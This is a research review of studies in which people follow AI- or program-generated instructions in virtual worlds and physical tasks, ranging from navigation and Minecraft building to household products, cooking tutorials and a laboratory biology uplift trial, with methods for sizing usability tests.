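Unlike a person, a simulated phone user usually understands an instruction the first time and never gets bored. Researchers can study how people behave, without risking damage, by having them follow a program's directions in a virtual world, usually a video game. The computer logs every move, and the world resets after each attempt. Most of this research dates from 2009 to 2021, and its programs were much weaker than current language models. But it includes tens of thousands of attempts by people to follow machine-written instructions.

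### A treasure hunt over the internet

In the GIVE challenge (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments), competing programs guided players to a trophy in a wall safe. Players had to press a button to move a picture aside, then press several more in the right order to open the safe. Other buttons did nothing or set off an alarm, which ended the game. Each program had a complete map of the world and sent new instructions as the player moved.

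*Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Byron, Koller and colleagues, 2009) describes the first round. Anyone could download the game, and a server randomly assigned each player one of five programs and one of three worlds. In three months, people in 48 countries played 1,143 valid games. Players found the trophy in 73% and 71% of games with the two best programs, 40% and 35% with the next two, and 18% with the last, which only told them whether they were getting "warmer" or "colder". The organisers included that program to check that the test could detect bad instructions, and its result also gives a rough idea of how often players succeed with hardly any help.

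The University of Texas at Austin's program had a 40% completion rate but did well on other measures. It gave one small step at a time, and players who finished took 129 seconds on average, compared with about 175 for the two best programs. Players rated it 4.9 out of 7 overall, the same as the program with a 71% completion rate. Their more detailed ratings suggest that unclear references to objects lowered its completion rate. It scored highest for explaining where to walk but lowest for making clear which object it meant, and one of the worlds was a single room full of similar buttons.

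Players in the first round could only turn by 90 degrees and move in fixed steps, so "move three steps forward" worked well. The second round, described in *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, 2010), had harder worlds and let players move freely, which made such instructions meaningless. Completion rates for the seven programs ranged from 3% to 47% over 1,825 games. A third round kept the same task. *Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues, 2011) gives rates of 32% to 70% for eight programs over 536 games, with an average of 57%. It lists the previous year's average as 29%, although the seven published rates average 22%. The programs had probably improved, but the worlds were different too.

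Some of the failures had little to do with the instructions. In the second round, most lost or cancelled games ended right at the start, and players rated the game poorly for enjoyment. People with a real problem to fix, such as a phone that is offline, have more reason to keep trying. In the third round, people who considered themselves more familiar with video games than most succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those who considered themselves less familiar. A test in a virtual world therefore partly measures skill with the controls, so testers should include gaming experience when they ask about prior knowledge.

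### How much detail to give

For *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020) paid people to build a house or a bridge in the video game Minecraft. Each person got one of three kinds of instructions:

- **Block by block:** where to put every block.
- **High-level:** whole parts at once, such as "build a railing".
- **Teaching:** block by block the first time a part came up, then by name.

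Between 20 and 25 people tried each combination. At least 89% of each group finished, partly because the program told players to remove any block they had misplaced. The groups differed in how long they took and in the mistakes they made.

The bridge's railings had an unusual shape. People given high-level instructions took 275 seconds on average and made 37 mistakes, while those given block-by-block instructions or the teaching version took about 175 seconds and made about 19. But people found the block-by-block instructions tedious, rating them 2.3 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for the teaching version. On the second railing, the high-level group took only 13 seconds because they had worked out the shape by trial and error, compared with 18 for the teaching group and 38 for the block-by-block group. Short instructions suited people who already knew the part, and teaching was the best compromise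 for those who didn't.

The house seemed to contradict this. Everyone knows what a wall is, but the high-level group took 244 seconds and the block-by-block group only 172. Köhn and colleagues looked at the time for each part. The high-level group had built the four walls fastest, in 76 seconds compared with 97, but then spent 155 seconds on the first two rows of the roof, compared with 53. The program had told them to build a row "to the top of the back right corner of the previous wall", which was correct but very hard to understand. By the third row, all the groups took eight or nine seconds. The real problem was one badly worded sentence, but from the total times alone, the researchers might have concluded that people need walls explained block by block.

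### Finding the way through photographed buildings

Google researchers ran a much larger test of indoor directions for *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Thirty-seven people made 11,886 attempts to follow directions through virtual buildings made of linked panoramic photographs. Each person saw the text and the view from the starting point, then moved from photograph to photograph. Three people tried each set of directions.

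Two of the programs, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, had learned to write directions from examples. Researchers often used their output to train navigation software, but nobody had checked whether people could follow it. A third program, Crafty, filled in templates with the names of nearby objects, producing text such as "curve left. you should see a tv ahead of you." Crafty had an advantage because it used a list of labelled objects, while the other two had to recognise objects in the photographs.

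The researchers also had people write new directions, then damaged copies of these by swapping direction words such as "left" and "right", swapping objects such as "bedroom" and "bathroom", or removing, repeating or reordering phrases. The table gives the results for 340 routes. BLEU and SPICE are automatic scores that compare a text with reference directions.

| Directions | People who arrived | Followers' rating (1 to 5) | BLEU | SPICE |
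|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75.1% | 4.25 | 9.9 | 21.0 |
| Same, phrases disturbed | 62.6% | 3.85 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Same, direction words swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 | 8.2 | 19.4 |
| Same, objects swapped | 51.3% | 3.33 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 3.83 | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| Crafty (templates) | 43.6% | 3.48 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 3.64 | 23.3 | 18.7 |

The two learned programs did about as well as the template, and all three did worse than even the damaged human directions. In buildings that were not in their training data, the learned programs had even lower rates, at 42.3% and 35.8%.

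The followers' ratings were only a rough guide to how well the directions worked. They rated EnvDrop's directions above human-written directions in which the direction words had been swapped, although the share of people who reached the destination was 11 percentage points lower with EnvDrop's. The rating question was whether the text contained mistakes, and someone who ends up in the wrong room may not realise that they got there because of a mistake in the directions.

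### Why word overlap failed, and what predicted better

BLEU ranked the programs almost backwards. It gave the two learned programs more than twice the score of the human directions, probably because the programs had learned to imitate the style of the reference directions, while the new human directions were about twice as long as the programs' text. Changing "left" to "right" affects only one word but can send the reader the wrong way. BLEU also barely changed when the researchers altered the phrases, although the arrival rate fell by 12.5 points.

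Three related scores, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, had the same problem. To measure it, Zhao and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Ignoring ties, it is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Across the nine sets of directions, none of the four scores had the desired relation to how well people found their way.

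The best method depended on what the researchers wanted to rank:

- **Sets of directions:** SPICE worked best. It compares the objects, properties and relations that two texts mention, not their exact wording. Its τ was between 0.44 and 0.78 (a 90% confidence interval) for a measure that rewards people for arriving without detours. For simply arriving, the interval was −0.06 to 0.61, so nine sets were too few to be sure.
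- **Individual texts:** Software followers and a "compatibility model" did better. The compatibility model had learned to tell whether directions match a route, using both good examples and deliberately mismatched ones, so it needs no reference text. On the learned programs' directions, both this model and the average result of three software followers had a τ of about 0.24 with people's arrival.

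A τ of 0.24 means ordering about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. This might be good enough to filter thousands of texts but not to approve individual ones. Software followers also couldn't reliably rank the nine sets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the sets' varied styles, since the software had trained on only one style. Testers should therefore be wary of using a software follower to compare directions from different writers.

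Reading for errors can also make directions seem harder to follow than they are. *Less is More* (2021) describes a later program whose directions both people and software could follow, even though the researchers read them critically and found only 16% free of any weakness. Weak descriptions of landmarks made up 62.9% of the errors. Wrong or missing turns were less common, but the researchers noticed that people found it harder to recover from these.

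### Learning from what followers do

Tests like these can also provide training data. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, used a game in which a program and a person collect matching sets of cards. The program sees the whole world, plans which cards the person should collect and writes an instruction. The person sees only what is ahead. After each instruction, the person answers two questions: whether they followed all of it and found everything correct, and whether it was well written. The program then learns from what happened:

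1. If either answer is no, the text becomes a bad example for the program's plan.
2. If both are yes, the text becomes a good example for the route the person took, even if the program had intended something else.
3. If both are yes and the person also did what the program had planned, the text becomes a good example for that plan too.

The second rule makes use of misunderstandings. If the program's text was meant to send the person to two green stars but sent them to a red heart, the text is still a good description of how to reach the red heart.

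Bad examples needed special treatment, because a model can go on lowering the probability of a bad text forever, and this would swamp everything else it learns. Kojima and colleagues therefore multiplied the effect of each bad example by a weight:

w = P_now(text) / P_then(text)

P_then is the probability the model gave the text when it wrote it, and P_now is the probability it gives the text now. As the text becomes less likely, the weight shrinks towards zero.

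The share of instructions that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3% over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions. The researchers brought back the original program in the last round to check whether the players had simply improved, and it scored 45.1%, almost the same as at the start. Success on the hardest instructions, which involved three cards, rose from 1.6% to 32.9%. The experiment cost $2,895, or about 11 cents per instruction.

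The instructions also became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary, whereas training against an LLM judge had made recipes and other procedures longer. The program increasingly left out landmarks. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people may make up for a missing landmark by exploring, in which case training would not correct the omission. The effect seems to have been small. When their figures are combined, the share of instructions that left out necessary details rose from about 5% to about 7%, while the share with a wrong direction fell from about 21% to 9%.

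### Directions from current language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people follow a current model's directions through a virtual world are hard to find. Researchers now tend to have software follow or judge the directions instead. *GIST* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues' finding as a reason not to score directions by word overlap, and uses a language model to grade them. *GROKE* (2026) has a model follow directions on map data.

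In *VTInstructor*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several language models images from indoor routes and had them write directions for a software follower. The follower reached the goal 61.6% of the time with human directions, 48.6% with directions from Qwen3.5-Plus, 48.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.9% with GPT-5.4 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. With directions from the researchers' own specialised program, it succeeded 63.3% of the time. With Claude's directions, the follower came close enough to the goal at some point on 48.8% of routes but often didn't stop there, so the directions may have described the end of the route poorly.

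Zhao and colleagues found software followers unreliable for this kind of comparison between writers. People might well rank these models differently, or follow all of their directions much more successfully. Three people rated directions for 50 videos of real buildings and strongly preferred the specialised program's to GPT-5.4's, but they didn't try to follow the directions. Yang and colleagues also trained their program to score well on BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, the four scores that had failed five years earlier. They say that running a software follower during training would have taken too many resources.

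### What a virtual world leaves out

Having people follow instructions in a virtual world can reveal faults that would go unnoticed if a language model played the user. On a virtual version of the router, a person following step 3 would probably just click the reset button, even if a simulated user would hold it for ten seconds. The log would record the short press, and the tester could run the same test with hundreds of people.

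Clicking on a button in a virtual world doesn't show whether a paper clip would fit the hole or whether the person could feel the button move. Virtual tools and materials are also easier to handle than real ones. A Minecraft block lands exactly where the player puts it, weighs nothing and can be replaced for free, whereas a real shelf can slip while someone is holding the screwdriver, and a cook who burns the nuts has to buy more. Virtual worlds are therefore best for testing whether people can find things, identify the right object and do the steps in the right order. They are a poor test of instructions that depend on force, texture, smell or drying time.

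The danger of following the instructions is harder to judge. In a virtual world, the tester can let people make a harmful mistake, such as mixing the wrong cleaning products, and see whether a warning came too late to prevent it. But the test won't show how often they would make that mistake at home. People who know they can only lose a game may skip a warning they would otherwise read, and people in a real kitchen may be tired, in a hurry or looking after a child.

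## What happened when people followed AI guidance in physical tasks

In a few recent trials, people used AI guidance to work with real objects, such as screws, dough and laboratory equipment. They had to attempt the tasks, unlike the older adults who only said they could follow GPT-4o's solutions. In some trials, the AI rewrote manuals, illustrated steps that researchers had prepared, or talked people through them. In the largest, it answered whatever questions beginners in a laboratory chose to ask. Each trial therefore tested only part of what a chatbot does when someone asks it for instructions.

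### Blind people and four household products

In *Lost in Instructions*, Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) watched seven blind people, aged 27 to 68, work with four household products in June and July 2025. Participants had the manufacturers' manuals and their usual AI tools, mainly Be My AI and Seeing AI, which read out and describe what a phone's camera captures. Two people also used ChatGPT. Participants expected the tools to turn diagrams and printed text into steps they could follow by touch. The researchers gave each person about four times as long as sighted members of the team had needed.

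Only one attempt succeeded without help. A former carpenter assembled a ring light, a small round lamp with a phone holder, in 10 of the 12 minutes allowed. The paper reports an overall completion rate of 2.4% (1 in 42), which counts setting up a device and finding a fault in it as two tasks. The table shows how well people did on the steps within each task.

| Task | Manual | Average step accuracy |
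|---|---|---|
| Assemble a desk organiser | One printed page that relied on diagrams | 11% |
| Assemble a ring light | Web page with one action per step | 48% |
| Set a lamp timer | Two-column PDF in two languages | 11% |
| Find out why the timer stays off | Same PDF, which doesn't cover faults | 0% |
| Set an alarm clock | Fold-out sheet with six columns in three languages | 0% |
| Find out why the alarm doesn't ring | Same sheet, which doesn't cover faults | 0% |

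These figures look worse than they would under ordinary scoring. A step counted only if the person did it correctly without help, and one error made every later step count as wrong. The score therefore measures how far people got before their first mistake. Suppose someone gets each of four steps right 70% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. An ordinary count would give 70%, but under this rule the average score is:

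(0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) / 4 ≈ 44%

The rule makes more sense for the desk organiser, where a panel in the wrong slot can block the next one, than for the alarm clock. The clock's manual begins with a test mode, so someone who failed to start the test but then set the alarm correctly would still score zero.

The zeros for finding faults suggest that the AI tools couldn't make up for advice missing from the manuals. They don't show how well the tools rewrite instructions, because the manuals had no advice on faults to rewrite.

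### Bad text, bad layout and bad photographs

Reddy and colleagues went through the videos to find out what had slowed people down. Many of the problems were in the text that the AI tools produced:

- Even when people asked for details they could feel, about 80% of the answers relied on colours, printed labels or figures. People spent 20% to 30% of their time asking again.
- The researchers found invented or wrong information in 64% of all the answers. One tool described an AM/PM slider that the alarm clock doesn't have, and another answer told someone to listen for a click that never came.
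- The names of parts changed. The same piece of the desk organiser was a "rectangular mesh", then a "shelf", then a "black panel".
- Many steps combined several actions, and people replayed each one eight to ten times.

Other problems, with the manuals' layout and the camera, took up about 10% to 15% of the time. Screen readers mixed the English and Spanish text because of the PDF's columns. People had to retake photographs when a hand was in the way or the picture was out of focus. Pop-up advertisements on the ring light's web page made several people skip steps or do them in the wrong order, so the 48% probably understates how well that text worked.

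To judge only the AI's writing, a tester could remove these problems by supplying the manual as plain text. But a blind person at home would still face the advertisements and the scrambled PDF, so a test of the whole service should include them.

The study had no control arm. Nobody tried the products with the manual alone, or with a sighted person reading it aloud, so the results can't show whether the AI tools helped or made things worse. The closest comparison is the help Reddy and colleagues gave when participants asked for it. They described how to hold the product, how each part felt, where it went and how to check the result. People then needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than with the AI tools. Better wording probably explains some of that difference, but the researchers could also see what the person was doing and already knew the right answer.

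All seven participants regularly used AI tools with manuals, so lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the low scores. The more experienced users wrote shorter and more precise questions but were no more accurate. The former carpenter did much better than anyone else on the two assembly tasks but, like most of the others, scored zero on the timer and the clock. In a group of seven, this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that skill with the materials can matter more than skill with the AI. The models are also old (Be My AI ran on GPT-4 at the time), and current ones may well be better at describing a part from a photograph.

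### Pictures of the user's own table

Pictures in tutorials usually show someone else's things. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether generating pictures of the user's own things helps. Twenty-four people wore a headset that shows images alongside the real room. They made a strawberry matcha latte, shaped red-bean mochi (filled rice cakes), set a dinner table and arranged a bouquet of artificial flowers.

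For two of the tasks, each person saw still pictures and short clips from popular YouTube tutorials. For the other two, Google's Gemini models generated pictures and clips based on what the headset's camera saw. If the step was to pour matcha into milk, for example, the picture was meant to show the person's own bowl afterwards. Both versions used the same written steps and narration, which the researchers had adapted from existing tutorials, so the trial tested AI-generated pictures and clips rather than AI-written steps.

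Two researchers scored every step against a checklist without knowing which pictures the person had seen. The average score was 92.8 out of 100 with the generated pictures and 86.6 with the prepared ones. After adjustment for the task and the order, the difference was 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 11.5). People took about as long overall with either version, but they confirmed that they had finished a step about a second faster with the generated pictures, perhaps because they could compare the picture directly with the table.

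The results differed by task:

| Task | Generated pictures | Prepared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Bouquet | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| Mochi | 95.6 | 87.5 |
| Matcha latte | 91.8 | 80.5 |
| Table setting | 84.0 | 91.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant by itself. In the mochi task, 9 of 12 people made properly round balls with the generated pictures, compared with 4 of 12 with the prepared ones. When setting the table, only 6 of 12 put the dessert spoon and fork in the right places with the generated pictures, compared with 10 of 12 with the prepared ones. A possible explanation is that a dessert spoon goes in the same place on every table, so a photograph of any correctly set table will do, while a newly generated picture adds little and may show the spoon in the wrong place.

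The generated pictures contained many mistakes. In an earlier check of the models on 15 kinds of task, Wu and colleagues found at least one fault in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos. In the trial itself, participants reported something wrong or mismatched in 26 of the 48 attempts with generated pictures and 21 of the 48 with prepared ones. They could easily ignore some errors, such as a cup that grew a second handle, but others were more confusing. A mochi video showed five balls of dough when the text called for four, and a rubber band that suddenly appeared in a flower video made one participant go back over earlier steps.

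A generated picture of the user's own table can also make a wrong step more convincing. One participant said seeing their own materials "makes me think this must be how it should be done". Others trusted the YouTube clips more because a real person had done the steps. A test should therefore include some generated pictures with known errors and count how many people copy the errors.

The trial suggests that pictures matching the user's surroundings help even when they contain errors, which is useful because nobody can photograph every user's kitchen in advance. It doesn't show that AI-made pictures are better than good photographs, because the YouTube clips showed different tools and a different room. A photograph of a correct result on the same table might have worked at least as well.

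The 24 participants were aged 20 to 32, and 14 had already used AI for physical tasks. The researchers had laid out the ingredients and tools and chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm. People who have to find their own tools, or who have never used a headset, might benefit less.

### Recipes and a tourniquet with a live guide

The AI in *Generative Tutorial* did not check whether people had done a step correctly. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a system that tried to follow what people were doing. A language model put a prepared list of steps for each task into everyday language and handled the user's questions. Through a headset camera, the system could notice when someone did a step out of order, and it also spoke up when someone was taking too long.

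Twelve people from a US university, aged 19 to 29, made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet, a tight band that stops severe bleeding from an arm or leg. They did each task three times: once knowing only the goal, once with printed steps and once with the AI guide. The order varied. Since people had learned something by their second attempt, the fairest comparison uses only first attempts:

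| Guidance | Succeeded | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Printed steps | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI guide | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

People using the AI guide made errors on nearly as many steps as those using printed instructions, but their success rate was more than twice as high. The guide may have caught the most important mistakes while people could still correct them. The difference could also be due to chance, because the percentages could come from as few as two successes in seven attempts with printed instructions and seven in ten with the AI guide.

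Bellos and colleagues also tested whether people could later do the task without help. Of those who started with the AI guide, 67% succeeded, compared with 50% of those who started with printed steps. This is mildly reassuring, since the experiments on video recorders found that the easiest instructions for a first attempt can be worse for learning. But these groups were small too, and the test didn't measure whether people could still apply a tourniquet a month later.

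This trial was closer to a test of first aid than most studies of AI advice, but it left out two important risks. The system took its steps from a prepared list, so the trial didn't test whether a chatbot would write correct steps for a tourniquet. The participants were also students in a laboratory, while someone whose friend is bleeding may not have 187 seconds and may be too frightened to listen to a voice in a headset.

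### Eight weeks in a laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest of these trials, which the research organisation Active Site ran to investigate that concern. Participants had to get the procedure from the AI as well as carry it out. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

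Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers gave them goals for five tasks but no steps. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work alone. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was also available during the last two weeks.

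The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, so the AI had no clear effect on completion. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The AI group did get further through the tasks. Its completion rate was higher at 21 of 22 monitored steps and on four of the five tasks. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because steps in the same task depend on each other. If more people start a task, more will probably reach its second and third steps. An analysis that the researchers added later, combining all five tasks, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

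Several features of the design would also suit tests of recipes or repairs:

- **Goals without steps.** The trial tested everything from the first question to the finished result, as a live test of a chatbot does.
- **Hidden groups.** Participants handed in their work under code names. Two couriers, who took no part in the scoring, mixed the work from both groups before passing it to the assessors.
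- **Partial progress.** The researchers recorded intermediate steps as well as completion. Without them, the trial would have produced nine successes and little else.
- **Counting dropouts.** The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions stayed in the main analysis.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's senior authors. Four new frontier models came out during that time. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so including another model adds relatively little to it.

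No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the results describe mid-2025 models used by people who had to learn both the work and how to ask a model about it.

### Good test scores and poor results

The result surprised many people because the models had done well on written tests. According to METR, o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Biology experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the AI group did not show the predicted advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's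 forecasts.

One explanation is that a written test gives the model a much better question than a beginner would. The experts who write the tests include the relevant facts and use the right terms. A beginner may not know which facts matter, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph, which suggests that some of them didn't get the most out of the models. But on the one task where enough people succeeded to test this, those who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do noticeably better.

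Another explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice. The research organisations SecureBio and RAND found this when they reviewed the participants' conversations, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The participants' lack of hands-on skill therefore can't have been the only barrier. The review also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. That should help, but the finding is about the text, so a new trial would have to show whether beginners succeed more often with it.

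During the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to think the models helped them less than they had thought in the second week. People in the internet group, who had no AI, became more convinced that it would have helped them, so a survey of that group alone would have given a very favorable picture of AI.

Beginners can do much better when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI models outperformed beginners with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology tasks. The difference may come from the physical work, but it may also come from the number of steps. Answering a question on a screen takes far fewer steps than eight weeks of work, so there are fewer chances for one mistake to ruin the result. Professional scientists seem to notice a similar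 contrast. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

The gap can appear even in tasks that involve no physical work. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, models named a relevant condition about a quarter less often when people described the problem in their own words. When a model did name one, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. Participants with a model were also no better than the control group at deciding what kind of care to seek.

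Even experts don't always benefit from AI guidance. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although the model did well on its own. Physicians know which facts matter, so poorly chosen questions are a less likely explanation for their results. They may have ignored correct suggestions or given too much weight to their first idea.

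A company can find where its own instructions fail by running three checks. First, an expert writes a complete question and checks the answer, which shows how good the model is at its best. Next, the company checks the answers that ordinary users get to their own questions. Finally, it watches those users follow the answers. Suppose the expert's question gets a correct answer 95% of the time, users' questions get one 70% of the time, and only 35% of users reach the goal. Better follow-up questions from the chatbot could help with the drop from 95% to 70%. The drop from 70% to 35% may need clearer steps, pictures or help during the task.

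### What the words leave out

Some of the second loss comes from *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready, and a mechanic can feel a bolt start to cross-thread. Text is especially poor at conveying how something should feel, when to stop, and what a good result looks like.

One of Wu and colleagues' participants needed a video to understand how to roll the dough, and didn't know what to do when the matcha didn't go through the sieve as smoothly as in the demonstration. Another found that a photograph wasn't enough to show how to tie a bouquet. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because movements are easier to copy from a video than to follow from a description.

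But writers can describe more of this than they usually do. In interviews that Reddy and colleagues held before their trial, a blind participant gave an example of a good step: "Rotate clockwise with light finger force until you feel one click." The participant added that if there is no click, the user should back off and realign. This covers the direction, the force, the sign of success and what to do if the step fails, which sighted people would find useful too. Writers can also replace judgement with measurements. "Roast the chicken until the thickest part reaches 74°C" works for someone who has never cooked a chicken, as long as they have a thermometer.

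Experts can also overestimate how much a task depends on tacit knowledge. Researchers in the laboratory trial had expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group completed it. Calling a skill tacit is partly a prediction that beginners will fail without a teacher, and researchers can test that prediction by having beginners attempt the task without one.

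Pictures, videos and conversations each restore different information:

| Addition | What it can restore | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the goal | What a good result looks like | It may show a result that the user's materials can't produce |
| Video | Movement, speed and rhythm | It may arrive too late, or show the wrong action |
| Photograph from the user | What has happened so far | The model may describe the photograph instead of answering |
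| Live questions | The missing detail or the next repair | The user may not know what to ask |
| A system that watches | Mistakes that the user hasn't noticed | It may misread the scene or interrupt at a bad moment |

Material that a model generates during a task may not be ready when people need it. In Wu and colleagues' bouquet task, the video was ready at the start of only 5 of 72 steps, because people finished each step faster than the system could make the next clip. The delay did little harm with artificial flowers, but caramel can burn while someone waits for a video. Preparing pictures and clips before the person turns on the stove would be safer.

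Reddy and colleagues found that uploading product photographs often made the AI tools' guidance worse, because the tools lost track of the step the person was on. When a blind participant photographed the timer and asked whether a certain switch was the manual override, the tool might reply that the picture showed a person holding a timer. Current models are probably better at this, but a tester should check whether the answer still refers to the right step.

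None of these additions lets the follower feel how hard to press. A tester can find out whether a text depends on skills it doesn't teach by giving it to both beginners and experienced people. Suppose a bread recipe includes the step "knead the dough until smooth". If experienced bakers succeed and beginners fail, the recipe probably needs a video, a kneading time or a simple test, such as whether a stretched piece of dough tears. If the bakers also fail, a step or quantity is more likely to be wrong. The tester should watch the bakers closely, because they may add flour to dough that is too wet and forget to mention it.

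Developers of systems that write instructions often don't test the instructions by having someone follow them. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that turns engineering design files into assembly manuals. It takes the order of the parts, the quantities and the torque (how tightly to turn each fastener) from structured data, so the language model is less likely to invent them. A person must approve the manual before the system releases it. The researchers tried the system on a six-part product and checked that the manual had the right order and figures, but they didn't have anyone assemble the product.

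D'Souza and colleagues review earlier projects, including one that scored its instructions by their overlap with reference texts and another that checked its instructions on 50 simulated product variants. A correct torque figure gives assemblers a number so they don't have to judge tightness by feel, but it only helps those who have a torque wrench. Checking the written instructions won't show what people do without one.

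## Deciding how many runs are enough and combining cheap tests with costly ones

Finding faults in instructions takes only a few people, measuring a completion rate takes more, and comparing two texts usually takes even more. Watching seven blind people revealed many faults in AI-written guidance, but a trial with 153 laboratory beginners left it unclear whether AI helped them.

### The chance of seeing a fault

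If a fault affects a share p of followers, the chance that at least one of n followers runs into it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them miss it.

| Share of followers affected | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The 31% comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted this formula to user tests and expert inspections of 11 interfaces. On average, one test user or expert had a 31% chance of revealing a typical problem. Nielsen (2000) later popularised the advice that five users are enough for a round of testing.

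But the figure ranged from 12% to 58%. The 12% came from a set of office programs, where five people would find only about 47% of the problems. Fifteen people found 145 problems in those programs, 76 of which affected only one person. By the model's estimate, there were about 21 more that nobody had run into.

Using an average rate also overestimates how many faults five people will find. Suppose one fault affects 50% of people who follow the instructions and another affects 12%, for an average of 31%. Five people have a 97% chance of revealing the first and a 47% chance of revealing the second, so on average they find 72% of such faults. Calculating from the 31% average would give 84%.

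Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. Testing five people therefore works reasonably well on average but is risky for someone who will run only one round.

The first few people to test shopping sites found a much smaller share of the problems. For *Testing web sites* (2001), Spool and Schroeder watched 49 people do the same task on four sites. Perfetti reports in *Eight is Not Enough* that on one of them, a music shop, the first five people revealed only 35% of the problems. Each of the 18 people who tried that site ran into new ones. They were choosing their own CDs, so no two of them did quite the same thing.

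MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* helps reconcile these results by explaining that the 85% often quoted for five users applies only to problems affecting at least 31% of users on a given set of tasks. A saved text that everyone follows from the same start state fits this description fairly well. A live chat is more like the music shop, because each person asks different questions and gets different steps. A tester should therefore expect to keep finding new faults.

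Separate groups of users also need separate counts. Nielsen recommends testing three or four people from each group if there are two groups, or three from each if there are more, because the groups will share many problems. These numbers work less well for phone instructions. If a menu name is wrong only on Android, iPhone owners can't reveal it, and a test with three Android owners would miss a fault that affects 31% of Android owners about a third of the time.

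Somebody also has to notice the fault. *The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015) describes a study in which four evaluators watched the same recordings and together listed 93 problems. Only 20% of the problems were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one. If a fault occurs in 31% of sessions and a tester notices it in 70% of those, it is noticed in about 22% of all sessions, and the chance of finding it with five participants drops from 84% to 71%. A second person watching the recordings may be a better use of money than a sixth participant.

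### How precise a completion rate is

Suppose 8 of 10 people get their phones online. The completion rate is 80%, but another ten people might have done much better or worse. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of such tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

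Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. If 8 out of 10 people succeed, the formula gives an interval of about 49% to 94%, so the instructions might work for nearly everyone or only half. If 80 out of 100 succeed, the interval is 71% to 87%.

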